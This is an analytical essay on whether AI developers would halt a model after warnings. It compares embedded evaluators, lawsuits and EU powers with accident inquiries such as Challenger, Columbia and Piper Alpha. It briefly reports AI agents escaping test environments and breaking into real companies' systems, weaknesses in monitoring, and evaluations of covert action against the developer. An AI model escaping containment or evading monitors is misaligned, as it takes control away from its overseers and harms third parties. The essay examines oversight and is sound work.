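OpenAI piloted an external review of its internal AI monitoring in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, and they found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

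On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

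These are useful projects by capable people, and Mowshowitz welcomes them, but he argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

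Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree that it has retreated from the promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during a collaboration with outsiders, so they have a grievance, but the published scope of the projects independently supports their complaint.

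OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. AI companies worry that evaluators could leak secrets to competitors, and hackers can target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are good reasons to issue company laptops and restrict access to model designs, but weaker reasons to leave out a check on whether the company keeps its commitments, because that check would mostly require reading records of decisions and asking people about them.

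### Can evaluators see decisions?

An evaluator with access to a model can learn what it does, but to learn whether the company would halt, the evaluator also needs to see what happens to a warning after the test team raises it.

METR's team at Anthropic has a fair chance of seeing this. It has about the same access as the people who write risk assessments, and it can publish findings about the company's practices. However, it is not allowed to read legally privileged material, which could be a serious gap. Executives deciding whether to withdraw a flawed product will normally consult lawyers, so the frankest discussion may be in privileged messages, even if Anthropic doesn't intend to keep it from METR.

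OpenAI gives outside investigators a narrower view. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that an executive had dismissed her test result, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still alert readers by disclosing that OpenAI had declined. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, and OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions. Of the planned work, this comes closest to examining whether warnings change what OpenAI does.

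An embedded evaluator could fill the largest gap in the public record, which is the warnings that a company received and ignored. It would only have to publish, every six months, how many serious warnings it saw and how many led to a delay or a halt, which would not reveal any trade secrets. The count would still miss warnings that staff withheld, so the evaluator would also need the right to talk to employees in private. METR asked for this right in October, along with timely publication and openness about redactions.

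### Investigations with legal force

A state can demand information that a company withholds from embedded evaluators, and California is trying to do so. On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed its four agreements, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

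The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and deceived the public about its safety measures. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

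OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in to understand and address such behaviour. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models enter real companies' systems during tests. However, OpenAI's reply does not address the allegation about its own warning signs.

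The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two very different possibilities. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the early signs. If that is all that happened, the company failed to detect and escalate the problem, and nobody had to decide whether to stop. If the state shows that leaders understood the danger and let the tests run, that would be strong evidence that they would also carry on after other warnings. Internal messages and sworn testimony could settle whether the leaders understood.

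A lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain such evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state can ask a judge to order a reply, whereas an evaluator could only report that the company had not answered. Testimony in another lawsuit made public the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested.

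Litigation is slow, and a settlement could leave the important documents sealed. Lawsuits may also discourage staff from writing warnings down, if a company's lawyers tell them that their messages could end up in court. That would weaken the escalation that a halt depends on.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can intervene while a model is still on sale. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. These powers apply most clearly to models on the European market and are a less certain remedy for a danger that arises during training or internal deployment in California.

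Obeying such an order is little evidence that a developer would act willingly, but the regulator's power to intervene can still strengthen a safety case. In the earlier invented example, the developer's own response worked 43% of the time. If a regulator would succeed in 30% of the remaining cases, a failed safety case would lead to a halt about 60% of the time (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.30). The regulator must first learn of the problem, however, and that may require the company or an insider to report it.

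### How the four compare

| Method | Independence | Access | Power to compel | What it can show about willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | Low, unless an outsider designs them | The staff and systems in the exercise | None | First reactions, if the drill is a surprise |
| Audits and external reviews | Mixed; developers choose the reviewer and may redact | Mostly documents, sometimes data and interviews | None | Whether the company follows its procedures and corrects a weak argument |
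| Embedded evaluators | Good for METR, doubtful for a business partner | Close to that of risk staff at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | None, but METR can publish without Anthropic's consent | How leaders treat real warnings, if evaluators can see the decisions |
| Legal investigations | High | Internal records and sworn testimony | Strong | What leaders knew and chose in the past |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of directly observing whether a developer is willing to act, and they could also make drills more convincing. METR's team at Anthropic could choose the date of a surprise drill, plant the failing result with the board's consent, and publish how long each step took. Anthropic's leaders would not know when they were being tested, and they could not keep a bad result private. The company would need to agree to this only once, before anyone knew the result.

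## What accident inquiries in other industries found about ignored warnings

Unlike drills, accident inquiries examine cases where stopping was expensive and managers carried on. Many can make witnesses testify and organisations hand over internal records, so they can establish who knew what, and when. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, held 180 days of hearings, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*. Investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle.

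Accident inquiries are weak evidence of how often organisations ignore warnings. Suppose engineers object before 100 launches, and managers listen 60 times and overrule them 40 times. If two of those 40 launches end in disaster, inquiries will cover those two, and nobody will investigate the other 98 decisions. Investigators also know how events turned out, which can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

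### Challenger: a recommendation reversed overnight

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly in the cold. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F.

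NASA managers disputed Thiokol's advice not to launch, and one said he was "appalled" by it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about 30 minutes. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat", and four managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

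The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that, because even on the fatal flight, as commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, five of the joints did not fail.

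In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used only data from before the Challenger accident to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. That risk is intolerable for a crew, but it also means the joints would probably have held. NASA was able to launch because its rule required proof of danger, whereas a rule requiring proof of safety would have made it wait.

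Both the decision step and escalation failed here. The launch director and the top shuttle managers never heard about the objection, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had. A mid-level NASA manager admitted deciding not to pass it on. Those senior officials also didn't know that NASA's booster manager had waived a launch restriction concerning the O-rings for six flights in a row.

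### Columbia: the photographs nobody took

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day and asked for military images of the wing in orbit. Engineers made two more requests that week. A manager phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

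The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted eight missed opportunities to learn more about the damage to the shuttle. The main failure was in escalating concerns to managers. The engineers sent their formal request for images of the damage through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought it was optional. The management team heard a three-minute version of a 40-minute briefing on the damage. The briefing's reassuring conclusion relied on software designed for much smaller debris. The software had predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the software usually overestimated damage.

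The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA had received similar advice after Challenger, when the presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office without that authority. Congress's auditors warned in 1990 that safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and the Columbia board found the same problem in 2003. NASA had resumed flights in 1988 without fixing it, so the response to Challenger also failed at the last step, which was to keep flights on hold until the problem was fixed.

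### Davis-Besse: a negotiated deadline

In August 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, asked the operators of certain plants to inspect tubes for cracks by 31 December or justify waiting. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed with the company that the plant would shut down on 16 February.

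Nearly three weeks after the shutdown, the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Leaking acid had eaten through to a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged and begun to crack. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's auditors at the GAO called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

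Whether the delay was a mistake is still debatable. The NRC's inspector general wrote that a wish to save the company money had largely driven the delay, and that the agency seemed to want "absolute proof" of danger before closing a plant. In the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), the commissioners called most of his findings unfair. They said that the expert staff had unanimously found a short delay safe, that the inspection confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks, and that the staff had not known about the corrosion.

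The commissioners are partly right about hindsight, since the corrosion had probably lasted several years and 47 extra days may not have added much. But GAO also found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to close a plant and went more than a year without giving a rationale for its decision. That criticism doesn't depend on what the inspection found. GAO added that the NRC's own risk estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted, which NRC (2004) denied.

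In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the reactor, and it agreed to pay $28 million. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own test results could be misled in the same way.

The NRC was much firmer about the restart. It kept the plant shut for two years and then ordered five years of annual independent assessments of the plant's engineering and safety culture, according to the NRC's *EA-03-214*.

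### Piper Alpha: neighbours that kept pumping

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental operated. The disaster killed 167 people. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 on board survived.

Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore as Piper Alpha, and both kept pumping after the first explosion there. This kept pressure in the shared line, which helped oil flow back to the burning platform. According to the anonymous blog moonmetrix, Tartan began to shut down production about 40 minutes after the explosion and Claymore after about an hour. Cullen found that the neighbouring platforms' managers were unprepared for an emergency on another platform. Engineers could have stopped the oil quickly, but the managers were slow to decide.

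An earlier halt might have saved some lives, but probably not all. moonmetrix argues that stopping the oil sooner would have helped, but that nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time. That fits SPE's *Process Safety*, which attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas in three high-pressure pipelines.

Occidental had also received warnings. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the company kept its diesel fire pumps in manual mode during diving work, against a recommendation, and that many sprinkler heads had long been prone to blockage. Cullen told a conference in 2018 that managers had rejected fireproofing and undersea shut-off valves as impractical, according to The Press and Journal.

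Cullen made 106 recommendations. The best known is that operators should have to submit a safety case for each offshore installation, which British law has required since the early 1990s.

### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the hazard

A safety case can also fail to prevent an accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct.

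BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod, which the Ministry of Defence accepted in 2005, should have caught this danger. But Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot duct. People tend to treat a safety case as paperwork when they think they already know the answer, and Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

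Nobody detected the flaw in this accident, so there was no warning to escalate. Of the five accidents, this one is the closest to a failed AI safety case. A reviewer could have found the flaw by counting the unfinished entries.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry considered and rejected this, and that an influential paper on AI has since suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. A second document would help only if the people writing it wanted to find problems.

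### Tylenol: a halt that worked

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson first withdrew the affected batches. Within a week of the first deaths, it recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, which cost it more than $100 million. It brought the capsules back that November in visibly tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol's market share fell from over a third to less than a tenth, then mostly recovered within a year.

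The company deserves credit for acting quickly and broadly, but several things made the decision easier. The deaths were public, and an unknown criminal was to blame. Customers were already avoiding the capsules, so continuing to sell them would have earned little. The company could offer tablets instead, and the recall cost less than 2% of its annual sales. An AI developer whose own test casts doubt on its best-selling model might have an older model to offer, but it would have none of the other advantages.

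The same company behaved very differently in 2009, when some packets of its painkiller Motrin turned out to be defective. A subsidiary sent contractors into shops to buy up the packets while posing as ordinary customers. A company's famous halt is therefore weak evidence of how it will act a generation later.

### Giving every worker the power to stop

Many industries have a rule, called stop-work authority, that any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that it had such a rule, but the board found that this claim did not reflect reality and that people sometimes disregarded safety "time outs".

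Surveys suggest that workers speak up much less often than they could. In *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), Ragain and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 employees, who reported stepping in about 39% of the time when they saw something unsafe. The results relied on employees' memories, and the researchers worked for a consultancy that sells training in how to intervene. The 39% includes quiet words with colleagues, so formal halts are presumably rarer. In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations that called for it. Those who kept quiet often feared punishment or damage to working relationships, or thought speaking up would change nothing.

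Flight data give a better measure, because they don't depend on what people remember or admit. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly positioned as it nears the ground. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) reported that pilots do this in only about 3% of the cases where the rule requires it.

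That number is discouraging, because the trigger is precise, the pilots' authority is clear and a second attempt usually takes only some fuel and a few more minutes. Nearly all the landings that break the rule end safely, which probably teaches pilots that the rule is too strict. In the foundation's survey, pilots who continued reported seeing less risk in the situation and discussing it less with their crew. They answered after making the choice, so some of this may be self-justification.

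Before the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, staff kept a unit running while they investigated a leaking pipe, although they had the authority to shut it down. The US Chemical Safety Board explained that workers might not use this authority because they expect someone more senior to decide, don't want to delay the work or fear reprisals.

### Signs that an organisation will not act

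The clearest recurring sign is that people who want to stop have to prove that continuing is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers were in this position the night before the Challenger launch. Columbia's engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without the images that could have confirmed this, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof". The inspector general made a similar complaint about Davis-Besse, though the NRC disputes it.

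Organisations also assume they are safe because they have not yet had a disaster. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers gradually stopped seeing it as a threat. Thirty uneventful years are poor evidence against a danger that needs a rare combination of events, though they are decent evidence against one that would appear every year.

Exceptions can become routine in much the same way. By 2003, NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

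| Sign | How to look for it at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| People who want to stop must prove danger | Ask what happens to a launch when a test result is unclear |
| Survival counts as safety | Check whether the safety case cites trouble-free use as evidence against rare dangers |
| Exceptions become routine | Count waivers and loosened thresholds, and how many have expired |
| Safety staff depend on the project for money | Find out who sets their budget and testing time |
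| Managers approve unfinished work | Count the open items in approved safety cases |

These signs should change an observer's estimate only if they are rarer in organisations that do stop, and inquiries into disasters can't show whether they are. Suppose 90% of companies that would ignore a serious warning put the burden of proof on those who want to stop. If 30% of companies that would act also do this, finding the sign lowers the estimated chance that a company would act from 50% to 25%. If 80% of them do, the estimate falls only to 47%. The Columbia investigators did study three organisations that manage high risks well, but chose them for their success, so that comparison can't show how common the sign is among organisations that would act either.

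### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

AI developers usually have less evidence than the engineers in these cases. Thiokol's engineers could compare temperatures and damage from earlier flights, and an NRC inspector at Davis-Besse had seen a picture of rust and acid deposits on the reactor lid two years before anyone found the hole. A developer may have only a disputed test of an ability that no model has yet used to cause a disaster. Warnings about AI will therefore rarely amount to proof, and a developer that requires proof before halting will hardly ever halt.

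Outside control of AI developers is also weaker than the NRC's control of Davis-Besse. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant and the legal power to close it, but it missed the corrosion and then negotiated the inspection date. Evaluators embedded at AI companies cannot order a halt. The European Commission can, but it has no inspectors stationed at the companies.

The people in danger were also easier to picture in the older cases. NASA's managers were deciding about seven named astronauts, and a platform manager could imagine his own crew in a fire. The possible victims of an AI model are mostly strangers, and the harm may come months after the decision. If anything, these differences should make a warning about an AI model easier to dismiss.

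The main reason for optimism is that AI developers can withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in about a day, and Anthropic removed two models worldwide at short notice. A developer can also restore a model quickly if the warning proves false, whereas the Davis-Besse reactor stayed shut for two years. Because a short halt disrupts so little, AI developers have less excuse than a reactor's owner for waiting until they are certain.

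However, software can also do damage quickly, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading showed. Even a fast shutdown of a model does not repair a network that its agents have broken into, just as stopping the oil from Tartan and Claymore would not have removed the gas already in Piper Alpha's pipelines.
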